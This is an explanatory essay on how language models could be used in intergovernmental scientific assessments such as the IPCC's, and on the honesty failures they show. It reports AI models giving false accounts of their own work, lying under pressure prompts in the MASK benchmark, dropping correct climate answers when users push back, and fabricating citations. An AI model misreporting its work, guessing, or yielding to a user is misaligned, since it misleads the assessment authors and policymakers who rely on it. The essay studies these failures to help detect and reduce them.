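# Honesty failures when language models synthesize evidence for intergovernmental scientific assessments

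## How assessment panels turn studies into findings, and where language models enter

An intergovernmental scientific assessment is a report in which experts, under a mandate from governments, judge what the research on a subject shows. The experts weigh studies that disagree, decide which to trust, and state how certain they are of each main conclusion, or finding. Governments then treat the findings as common ground when they negotiate or make policy.

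The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) founded it in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) reports that the panel does no research of its own. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess published work in three working groups, which cover, in order, physical science, impacts and adaptation, and ways of cutting emissions. Six assessment reports have appeared since 1990, and authors are now writing the seventh. IPBES, an intergovernmental platform, does similar work on biodiversity and ecosystem services, and UNEP's Global Environment Outlook covers the environment as a whole. In health, the nearest counterpart is the guideline process of the World Health Organization (WHO), whose panels also recommend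 what clinicians and health ministries should do.

### The path of a finding

In 2021 the IPCC's Working Group I reported that a system of ocean currents, the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), is very likely to weaken over the 21st century. It added, with medium confidence, that the circulation will not collapse abruptly before 2100. Such a report takes three to four years to produce.

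An IPCC report starts with an outline of chapter titles and indicative bullet points. Scientists draft it at a scoping meeting, and governments, meeting as the Panel, agree on it. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, typically five or six people for every place, and the elected scientists who lead each working group choose among them. Coordinating lead authors run a chapter, lead authors write its sections, and contributing authors supply technical material. Chapter scientists help with figures and check references, a role that developed in practice and does not appear in the formal procedures. These details come from the background paper for the IPCC's *Workshop on Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems, Workshop on Methods of Assessment* (2026), which members of the workshops' steering committee wrote and the Panel has not endorsed.

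The lead authors then find and read the literature, giving priority to peer-reviewed work. In the last cycle, Working Group I considered publications available by 31 January 2021, according to the IPCC report. Climate researchers mostly synthesize empirical studies through traditional literature reviews rather than systematic reviews, which follow a protocol fixed in advance for search, selection, data extraction and appraisal. Without such a protocol, there is often no search log that an outsider could use to check for missing studies.

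A chapter goes through four drafts. The "zero-order" draft stays within the author team. Outside experts review the first-order draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments join the experts in reviewing the second-order draft, which comes with a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, a short text for governments. The IPCC's procedures, last amended in Batumi (IPCC, 2013), require authors at every stage to identify differing views that have significant scientific support, and the arguments for them. Authors must also accept each outside comment or give a reason for not doing so, and review editors check that each comment got fair consideration. After the final draft, governments comment on the summary once more and send delegates to a plenary session.

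Delegates there *approve* the summary, discussing it in detail and agreeing on it line by line. They only *accept* the chapters. Acceptance signifies that the report gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, and the report's cover must carry the words "not approved in detail". The 2021 line-by-line session on the Working Group I summary ran remotely for two weeks, according to Carbon Brief's *The IPCC's sixth assessment report on climate science* (2021). Delegates therefore went through the summary's sentence on the Atlantic circulation word by word, but relied on the chapter authors and reviewers to have handled the underlying studies carefully. Authors may afterwards adjust the chapters to match the approved summary, which insiders call "trickle-back". The IPCC then publishes the reviewed drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

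### The scale of the work

The Sixth Assessment Report cites about 60,000 references, including 32,000 in Working Group II's volume, and each working group's volume is 2,000 to 3,000 pages long. Working Group III's authors received 22,000 comments from experts and another 32,000 from experts and governments in that cycle. The Seventh Assessment Report has 664 authors and review editors across the three working groups.

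Working Group I's figures show roughly how much work falls to each author. In *Review of the references of the WG1 contribution to the AR6*, Chavelli counted 13,487 distinct references, with between 858 and 1,918 in a single chapter. By the IPCC's count, 31 coordinating lead authors and 167 lead authors, all of them volunteers, developed the chapters, or roughly 68 references each. They received 23,462, 51,387 and 3,158 comments in successive review rounds, according to an IPCC infographic, which is close to 400 per author.

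The IPCC cites a shrinking share of climate research. Al Khourdajie (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, cites evidence that the number of studies in IPCC reports, as a share of all climate studies in the Web of Science index, fell from 60% in the first assessment to around 15% in the sixth. Part of that fall may reflect authors being choosier, and authors assess more papers than they cite. The references are also mostly in English. Carbon Brief's *What 13,500 citations reveal about the IPCC's climate science report* estimates that only 11 of Working Group I's references were in another language.

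The schedule adds to the pressure. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 governments agreed on the IPCC's budget for 2027 but deferred a decision on the dates of the seventh assessment's three main volumes to a March meeting in Singapore. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four options from the October session, two of which would have all three volumes finished by the autumn of 2028, about three years after the authors were selected. A tool that might save authors months of reading has an obvious appeal under those conditions.

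### The vocabulary of certainty

The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the two scales that IPCC authors use to describe certainty. These scales make up the panel's calibrated language, in which each fixed term has a defined meaning.

Authors base *confidence* on two ratings. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they rate agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to set confidence at very low, low, medium, high or very high. The mapping is deliberately loose, so two teams with the same pair of ratings could choose different levels, though more evidence and more agreement should increase confidence. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report the two ratings without assigning a confidence level. Confidence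 is not a probability, so "medium confidence" does not mean a 50% chance.

*Likelihood* does express a probability. Authors may derive it from statistical analysis, from model runs or from a structured survey of expert views.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
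| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors can also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). Several of the ranges are nested, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", and authors should choose the most informative wording. If they give a likelihood without stating confidence, the reader may take confidence to be high or very high.

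The Atlantic finding uses both scales. The authors put the probability of weakening at 90% or more. They gave no probability for abrupt collapse, but had medium confidence, based on the evidence and the level of agreement, that it will not happen before 2100. Nobody can turn that confidence level into a percentage without inventing a number.

Each key finding should be backed by what Mastrandrea and colleagues call a traceable account, a passage in the chapter describing the evidence and the agreement. Wrong citations in this account can distort the confidence level. Suppose a chapter rates evidence as robust because of ten consistent studies, and four of them turn out not to support the claim. The evidence might then deserve only a medium rating, and the confidence level could fall too, even though the wording of the finding has not changed.

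WHO guideline panels use a more standardized process to rate certainty. A steering group inside WHO defines the scope. A guideline development group of outside experts specifies the patients, treatment, alternative and important outcomes for each question. A review team carries out or updates a systematic review for each question and rates the certainty of the evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluations). The guideline group weighs that rating together with harms, costs, feasibility and patients' values, and makes a strong or conditional recommendation. External reviewers comment, and WHO's Guidelines Review Committee must approve the result, but member governments do not negotiate the text line by line.

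GRADE has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomized trials usually starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers can lower the rating for any of five reasons:

- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies;
- inconsistency, when results differ and nobody can explain why;
- indirectness, when the patients, treatments or outcomes are not quite those in the question;
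- imprecision, when small numbers leave a wide range of possible effects;
- publication bias, when studies with unwelcome results have probably stayed unpublished.

The rating for a set of trials with inconsistent results and few participants could drop two levels, from high to low. Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when an effect is very large. Since they record a reason for each step, a reader can dispute one step without revisiting the whole rating. The IPCC scales leave more to the author team's discretion.

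### Language models, retrieval and agents

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing to predict the next piece of text, then train it further to follow instructions and produce answers that human raters or automatic graders score highly. It generates an answer one word or part of a word at a time. The training text has shaped the numbers, but the model contains no catalogue of papers to consult, and it generates correct and invented references by the same process. Software usually selects each piece of text with some randomness, so the same question can yield different answers.

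Retrieval-augmented generation supplies a language model with passages from a document collection when it answers a question. The software first cuts the documents into short passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, it finds the passages that match best, either by shared keywords or by *embeddings* (lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together). It then gives the model those passages with the question, and the model writes an answer from them, usually with citations. The answer draws on real documents, but the model may still misrepresent them, and a passage that the search misses cannot inform the answer.

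A research agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. Given a task, the model produces a plan and a first search query. Software runs the query and returns the results, and the model chooses the next action, repeating this until it writes a report. The "deep research" functions in ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity work roughly this way. An agent can follow citations to studies that a single lookup would never reach, but the IPCC workshop paper lists compounding errors among the known shortfalls. If the agent wrongly discards a study at the third step, that study is missing from everything that follows.

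### Where models enter

Authors begin by searching for studies. They have traditionally queried databases with keywords joined by "and" and "or", which can miss papers that use other terms. Semantic search tools such as Elicit and SciSpace search by meaning instead, and multilingual models could find papers that an English query would miss. An agent can combine many such searches, but the author then has less of a record to inspect unless the tool keeps one.

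The next stage is screening, which means deciding which records to keep. Many screening tools are classifiers that generate no text. Experts label a sample of records as relevant or irrelevant, and the classifier learns to sort the rest. In a variant called active learning, the classifier updates its predictions as the experts label more records, and ranks those most likely to be relevant first. The workshop paper envisages filtering more than 50,000 records this way. General-purpose language models can now screen records using written inclusion criteria instead of a labelled sample, but without that sample, reviewers lose a ready-made check on the models' accuracy. Recall, the share of all relevant studies that are kept, is the most important measure at both this stage and the previous one.

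Data extraction means copying results and study details from papers into a structured table. A model can do this for hundreds of papers in the time a person needs for a few. Its mistakes are hard to see because a wrong sample size looks like a right one, and the people who later combine the studies work from the table and seldom return to the papers.

*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) reports a realistic trial of drafting, in which 13 climate scientists, many of them experienced leaders of IPCC reports, used an assistant built on Google's Gemini models to write an assessment of the stability of the same Atlantic circulation. Over five weeks in November and December 2025, the group went through 104 versions and synthesized 79 papers in about 46 hours of logged time. The participants guessed that comparable work would normally take 100 to 200 person-hours.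 The implied time saving is uncertain because there was no comparison group, the log missed work outside the tool, and the scientists were co-authors of the paper alongside staff of Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini.

In that trial, the assistant first expanded the scientists' outline into a full draft. It then went through about 1,660 papers in batches, kept the most relevant sources for each section, and revised the text to cite them, so it had written the prose before it selected the evidence. The scientists then took over, and the number of references grew from 26 to 79. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn IPCC authors that their views can become anchored on previous versions more than is justified. A fluent machine-written draft is also a previous version, and no expert has yet debated its content.

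Language models could also enter the process through review comments, though this is less discussed. Authors have tens of thousands of comments to answer, and could have a model sort them by topic, spot duplicates and propose replies. A poor reply may dismiss a valid objection, and review editors would have to catch the mistake. Reviewers can use the same tools to write comments, which would increase the number to answer.

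Language models enter last after publication, when the panel no longer has control. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* that the Sixth Assessment runs to around 8,000 pages and that readers already put its text through chatbots. Services such as ChatClimate and ClimateQA answer questions partly from IPCC reports. A chatbot's paraphrase can drop a qualifier such as "medium confidence" from a summary whose wording delegates spent two weeks settling. A minister may then read an incorrect version of a finding that was correct when published.

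### Models upstream of the panel

The researchers whose papers a panel assesses can use the same language models as the people who write, review or read the assessment, and their AI-assisted work reaches the panel as published literature. Al Khourdajie distinguishes between the IPCC as a producer of AI-assisted material and as an assessor of such material published by others. The IPCC can choose not to produce this material, but it can hardly avoid assessing it, because the climate literature already relies on machine learning to process data and find patterns, and researchers can now also use a model to do much of the work of a review article.

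Assessment panels are increasingly exposed to language models through reviews. IPCC authors can no longer read every primary study, so they rely increasingly on other people's syntheses. Meanwhile, AI agents have begun to make it possible to complete systematic reviews in hours instead of months, and some researchers fear a flood of low-quality ones.

A language model could misread an effect size while extracting data for a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many studies. If the journal's referees do not redo the extraction, the error could be published. A lead author could then cite the meta-analysis accurately, and an expert reviewer who checked the citation would find a real paper that supports the sentence. A rule that bars authors from writing assessment text with AI, such as the one for the IPCC's special report on cities, would not remove the error because it is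 already in the published meta-analysis.

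## What makes a model's output dishonest, and why training produces it

When a model misreads a number in a study, how far the error misleads anyone depends on how the model presents the number. A model filling in an extraction table from a barely legible scan of a trial report could enter "240 patients (scan unclear, please check)" or just "240 patients". If the true figure is 420, both entries are equally inaccurate, but the note prompts a reviewer to check the scan. Without it, the wrong figure goes straight into the meta-analysis.

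An honesty failure is output that gives the reader a false belief about the evidence, how much confidence it warrants, or the work the model did. This can happen even when the model describes the evidence accurately. For example, a model might correctly summarize a treatment's effect but claim to have read all 40 trials when it had opened only 12.

### Four kinds of misleading output

| Kind | Example | Tasks most exposed |
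|---|---|---|
| False statement | The table gives 240 patients for a trial that had 420 | Data extraction, citing sources |
| Misleading omission | A summary describes five studies that found a decline and leaves out two that found none | Search, screening, drafting |
| Misplaced confidence | A draft calls an outcome "very likely" on the strength of one modelling study | Wording of findings, GRADE ratings |
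| False report of the model's own work | A model reports screening 1,200 abstracts after reading 300 | Screening, searches by agents |

Fabricated references and unsupported citations are false statements that a reviewer can expose by looking for the source or reading it. Omissions are harder to catch because every sentence on the page may be true. False reports of work are also hard to catch because the model's own account may be the only record of what it did. For example, an agent that could not open a paywalled paper may not mention that it failed.

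One sentence can combine several of these failures. An agent might search for studies of the Atlantic circulation, lose half the results when a connection fails, and write that "studies consistently show a decline". That sentence omits the lost results, overstates how much the studies agree and implies that the search was complete. IPCC authors base confidence partly on agreement, so the sentence could lead them to assign a high rating instead of a medium one.

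### Whether a system without intent can be dishonest

Calling such output dishonest is contentious, because the word normally implies that the speaker believes something different from what they say. Some researchers keep to that meaning. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), for example, defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver take it as true. By this definition, a model that repeats a falsehood it believes is inaccurate but not lying.

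MASK is a benchmark of 1,500 test items, each about a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). The researchers give the model a "pressure prompt", a realistic situation in which a false answer would serve some goal, and record its statement. They also ask about the same proposition three times in neutral wording, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no matter. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. A second language model converts each response into a definite value, and a program then compares the statement with the belief. A mismatch counts as a lie, but an evasive answer does not. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

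Among ten prominent models from early 2025, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Those models are now old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. A comparison across 27 models may still be relevant. Models trained with more computing power answered factual questions more accurately (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). If that still holds, a panel cannot treat a high score on a knowledge test as evidence of honesty.

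Some of the prompts that MASK uses to pressure models resemble ordinary requests in assessment work. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six types of prompt, one of which gives the model a partial draft containing falsehoods and asks it to continue writing. A lead author creates much the same situation by pasting in a half-finished section that contains a mistake and asking for the next paragraph.

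Even so, a definition based on belief leaves out much of what can go wrong in evidence synthesis. Ren and colleagues exclude omissions. They write the intent to mislead into their scenarios and do not check for it in the model. They also record no lie when a model answers neutral prompts inconsistently, because they take it to have no belief to contradict. But inconsistency is typical of invented facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong. None of these would be a lie under MASK's rules, but any of them would give a reader a false date.

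Behaviour like this looks more like indifference to the truth than like lying. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished the liar, who keeps track of the truth to hide it, from the bullshitter, who does not care whether a statement is true. Some philosophers think the second description suits language models, since the same process generates both correct and invented references. The main objection is that models carry some information about their own reliability. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activity and its answers about its own certainty help predict whether it is right. Ren and colleagues removed the pressure to lie and then asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statements had been truthful. Its replies matched their scoring in 83.6% of cases. A defender of the indifference view could answer that a model may carry this information without using it when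 it writes.

Other people judge output by its effect on the reader rather than by the model's inner state. The definition of an honesty failure given above takes this approach, which suits an assessment panel because reviewers can compare a sentence with the underlying papers but cannot inspect a model's beliefs. It also covers both omissions and inventions. But a careless reader can misunderstand even a clear, accurate text, so the test needs a standard reader, such as someone who takes "likely" to mean a probability of 66–100%, as the IPCC defines it.

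The effect on the reader also does not show an author how to fix a failure, because the fix depends on what the model believes. If a model gives the right figure when asked neutrally and a wrong one under pressure, asking neutrally in a new session may recover the right figure. Rewording the question will not help if the model never had the figure, and someone has to look it up in the paper.

### Why guessing pays

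Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech offer the best-known explanation of why models state plausible falsehoods, usually called hallucinations. The explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. It can learn facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling, from many examples, but other facts are arbitrary. Nothing about a person's name indicates their birthday, so a model that has not retained the date can only produce a plausible-looking one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The publication details of a little-cited paper are similarly arbitrary, which may help explain why models invent references.

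The proof relies on a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can be used for this by labeling a statement valid if the model assigns it a high enough probability, and invalid otherwise. A model that generated few falsehoods would therefore also sort well. Kalai and colleagues show that, apart from some correction terms, the rate of false output is at least twice the rate of sorting mistakes. Where no pattern separates true statements from false ones, sorting is close to guesswork, so a model that answers anyway will often be wrong, even if its training text contains no errors.

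Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but often does not. The second part of the argument is that most benchmarks reward guessing. They award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance whenever *p* is above 0.

Suppose two models can each correctly answer the same 70 out of 100 questions. On the other 30, the first model answers "I don't know", while the second guesses and is right one time in five. The second model scores 76 to the first's 70 and ranks higher on the leaderboard, even though it makes 24 false statements and the first makes none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its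 scoring guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

They propose choosing a confidence threshold *t*, stating it in the instructions, and charging *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average value of answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from guessing, and should abstain. In the example above, the bolder model's score would fall from 76 to 4, while the cautious model would keep its 70.

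Kalai and colleagues want this scoring used in the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on. They think a separate hallucination test would help less, because a model that abstained when it should would still score lower on all the other benchmarks.

Public leaderboards influence training only indirectly, through what developers choose to optimize, but an experiment from earlier in 2025 provides more direct evidence that scoring rules shape how models express doubt. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Scoring answers only as right or wrong often made models' confidence a worse guide to their accuracy, and increased their wrong answers on other kinds of problem. The paper then added a penalty called the Brier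 score, the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer given with 90% confidence loses 0.81 points, while one given with 10% confidence loses 0.01. Training with this penalty improved both accuracy and the match between confidence and accuracy. The experiment did not test the particular penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose.

The scoring argument has several limits. A confidence threshold only works if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. A model that puts its chance at 90% when it is really 60% will wrongly answer whenever the threshold lies between the two. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes such overestimates as systematic. It also argues that theoretical limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination under any scoring rule, and that scoring only amplifies it. Kalai and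 colleagues point out that a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, so much depends on whether a system has to answer every question. An assessment panel doesn't need it to, since a person can fill a blank cell in an extraction table after a few minutes with the paper.

Giving the model a search tool also does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues accept that retrieval reduces hallucination, but right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing conclusive.

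I think the most serious limit for evidence synthesis concerns longer texts.

Kalai and colleagues analyse single factual questions and sort responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know", without accounting for how serious an error is. A chapter section makes dozens of claims, and it can slightly exaggerate some findings and omit others. A model can also avoid a penalty by leaving out a doubtful detail. If that detail is a study that conflicts with the others, a rule meant to prevent false statements might produce a misleading omission.

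An author could set a threshold in the prompt, such as asking the model to fill in a cell only if it is more than 90% sure. That may help, but it does not change the model's training, and Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models would follow such a threshold reliably.

### Agreement with the user

Guessing explains why a model fills gaps in its knowledge, but sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe or want, better explains why it would abandon a correct answer. Developers train models partly on human ratings, and people often rate agreeable replies highly, so training can make a model more agreeable as well as more accurate.

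*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions were deceptive or illegal. The study was about personal conduct, so it does not show how models respond to claims about evidence.

An experiment at the University of Oxford (2026) comes closer to testing the cause. Researchers trained models to be warmer towards users and found that this can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy. To check whether retraining itself was the cause, they also trained models to give colder, more direct replies. Those models performed as well as before or slightly better, according to Cherwell (2026), which suggests that the warmth was responsible. A developer who only wants to make a model more pleasant could therefore make it less reliable for an assessment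 author.

### The UNESCO and University College London study

On 16 November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that the study covered up to 33 models, nine climate and environmental datasets and 13 languages. The best models answered 88 to 96% of textbook-style questions correctly.

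In the sycophancy test, the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise, and finally with fabricated evidence. Every model changed correct answers, according to *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a UN news report republished by Global Issues. Some even endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, and about eight in ten of the changes came at the first sign of disagreement.

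The eight-in-ten figure is a share of the answers that changed, not of all answers or all models. As a rough example, a model that began at 90% accuracy and dropped 33 points would end at 57%, losing a little over a third of its correct answers. If eight in ten of those losses came at the first objection, mild disagreement alone would have lowered its accuracy by about 26 points.

A model that cannot check new evidence from a user may reasonably become less certain, so Ren and colleagues kept prompts of the form "new evidence suggests X" out of MASK. For the same reason, the fabricated evidence in the UNESCO test is an ambiguous measure of sycophancy. Simple disagreement is a much less ambiguous measure, because it gives the model no new information about the climate. Most of the changes in answers came after this kind of disagreement. Kitson (2026), in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon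 climate science when challenged*, quotes Leona Verdadero, UNESCO's lead author, as saying that the models have a "design flaw" in that they are "incentivised to agree with their user".

The news accounts do not name the 15 models, so an assessment author cannot tell how a particular assistant would do. The test also used settled facts and users who were wrong on purpose, whereas assessment authors are usually well informed and spend most of their time on questions that the literature has not settled. A model may have even less basis for resisting a user on those questions. The researchers asked models whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim, which is much closer to an assessor's work than a textbook question. Even the strongest systems were right only 71 to 77% of the time, before any pressure from a user.

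The study also asked models whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as their separate effects. They averaged 33.8%, where random guessing would score 33.3%. Average accuracy fell from 88.6% in English to 78.3% in Swahili, so the same tool may give authors better or worse answers depending on the language they work in.

### What happens when an author asks a leading question

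A lead author might ask, "Doesn't the recent literature show that the Atlantic circulation could collapse before 2100?" The wording shows which answer the author expects, and the author may also mention being an oceanographer, which resembles the claimed expertise in the UNESCO test. A sycophantic model would tend to agree and to select studies that support that answer. The author could then mistake a reply shaped partly by the question for an independent reading of the literature.

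Illustrative numbers show how much a question's wording could matter. Suppose that a model, asked neutrally, answers yes to 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. A yes then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by nine. Now suppose the question reveals that the author believes the claim, and the model answers yes to 97% of true claims and 36% of false ones. The 36% is the earlier 10% plus the 26 points from the rough calculation above, assuming that a leading question has about the same effect as a first objection. A yes now multiplies the odds by only 2.7, so it deserves far less weight, even though the reply may read just as confidently.

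A neutral question, such as "What do studies published since 2021 conclude about the timing of a collapse?", gives the model no answer to agree with. The author can also ask the leading question in both directions, using separate sessions so that the first answer does not influence the second. If the model agrees both that the literature points to a collapse before 2100 and that it rules one out, the author should disregard both replies and read the studies.

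## References to works that do not exist

A lead author who asks a model for studies of thawing permafrost might receive six real papers and one fabricated reference, all with the same format and equally believable titles. The fabricated reference is the kind of guess that right-or-wrong scoring rewards. It is easier to test than most false statements about evidence, because a checker only needs to establish whether the paper exists. Researchers have therefore been able to count fabricated references across millions of papers.

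### How a model composes a reference

Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, examine a reference that a model generated in a 2025 study to an article that does not exist. The reference attributes a review of single-session mental health treatments to Schleider, Abel and Weisz, in volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. Schleider does study such treatments, Abel and Weisz have published with Schleider, and the title reuses words from the titles of their real papers. The volume number fits the year, the page range fits the volume, and the DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to an article, begins like others from the same journal.

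A model can cite a work that does not exist because it writes a reference in order, and each piece only has to fit the pieces before it. The topic makes certain surnames likely, and the first surname makes that person's usual co-authors likely. The names and topic shape the wording of the title, the title narrows the choice of journal, and the journal and year narrow down the volume number and the opening characters of the DOI. Nothing in this process checks the whole reference against a catalogue. A specialist may recognise the names and be reassured that the work is real.

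The same process yields an accurate reference if the training text repeats it often enough. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer-science topics and checked all 100 by hand. Nineteen did not exist. Among the other 81, the more citations a paper had, the closer the model's version came to the real record (a correlation of 0.75, with citations on a logarithmic scale). Above roughly 1,000 citations, the match was almost word for word. The test was small and the model is now old, but the result suggests that reference errors are most likely for the recent and specialised papers that assessment panels need, because few people have cited them yet.

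Models also garble references to real papers. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested models without web search. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. Typically the model got the first author right and made up the rest. A reader can still find the paper, so the reference does not count as fabricated, but an automated check has to distinguish garbled references from fabricated ones.

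### What retrieval changes

Retrieval gives the model a real record to copy, which removes most of the need to guess, but only if the model uses it. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal questions, checked whether the sections models cited exist. With a search tool available, the 13 proprietary models invented none or almost none. Some small open models rarely or never called the tool, and one group of these invented between 2% and 23.8% of the sections they cited. This may be why *GhostCite* (2026), which covered an older generation of models, found no consistent benefit from online search.

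A model that searches can still rely on memory. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three search-enabled models the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for the full reference. The models searched in 97.4% of cases, yet only 50.9% of their entries were correct in every field. They got 92.7% of fields right for famous papers and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Most errors were missing or partly correct details, and invented details made up 1.8% of all fields. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the gap between famous and recent papers mainly to reliance on memory, although they also found signs that search engines had not yet indexed the newest papers properly.

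*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that models can also introduce errors while rewriting what they have found. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models had a list of papers to cite from, but up to 1.2% of their citations matched nothing on the list.

Agents have more steps at which they can invent a reference, but they do not necessarily invent many more. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses cited by ten systems, mostly from 2025 or earlier. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. The share was 10.7% for two deep research agents together and 4.8% for eight simpler search systems, but Google's agent reached 13.3% and OpenAI's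 only 3.5%.

More recent agents did better on a narrow task. For *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked five tools in July and August 2026 for articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern behind severe storms in western Europe. The tools named 120 articles in total, counting repeats, all of them real. The prompt required evidence that each article contained the phrase, which left little room for invention. The tools' main weakness was that they missed articles.

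### Settings and newer models

An author may not know a tool's settings, which can matter more than the question. In *Configuration Over Content*, presented at the health-economics conference ISPOR Europe 2026, Campbell, Kallmes and Cichewicz tested one widely used commercial model. They asked it for a "comprehensive narrative review" of how common type 2 diabetes is, first in a national population, then among South Asian women, then in a narrow age band of those women. They ran each version under five configurations and checked all 152 references.

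With reasoning on, where the model works through intermediate steps before answering, it fabricated 1 of 71 references. With reasoning off, it fabricated 21 of 54, and web search did not lower the rate. The free version fabricated 5 of 27. Narrower questions did not lead to more fabrications, which seems at odds with Niimi's finding that models recall obscure papers poorly. This may be because the model chose how many references to give and kept the lists short, so it could limit them to papers it could recall.

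The difference between 1 in 71 and 21 in 54 is too large to be due to chance, but the exact rates are uncertain. One fabrication in 71 is compatible with a true rate of several percent, and the audit covered only one model. Campbell and colleagues, who recommend purpose-built tools, work for Nested Knowledge, which makes software for evidence reviews.

A much larger experiment found a smaller effect in the same direction. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, had the model suggest 20 references for each of 1,000 papers, without search. They verified 78.3% of the references at low reasoning effort and 84.8% at high effort. The share with no acceptable match fell from 12.4% to 6.8%, and the remaining references were possible matches. Some unmatched references may still exist, so 6.8% is roughly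 an upper limit on the share that the model invented entirely at high effort.

Topaz and colleagues gave their 26 models the harder task of supplying the one reference missing from each of 69 biomedical passages. The five models released in 2026 fabricated references 35.3% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of any model, 10.2%, partly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were fabricated. But in 50 of the passages, the original reference was itself a fabrication that had appeared in print, so there may have been no suitable paper to recall. In Mobini and colleagues' experiment, models could pick any relevant paper, including famous ones.

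*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* requested references for 70 recommendations from orthopaedic guidelines. Of the 2,736 references the model returned, 7.1% were fabricated and fewer than half were correct in every detail.

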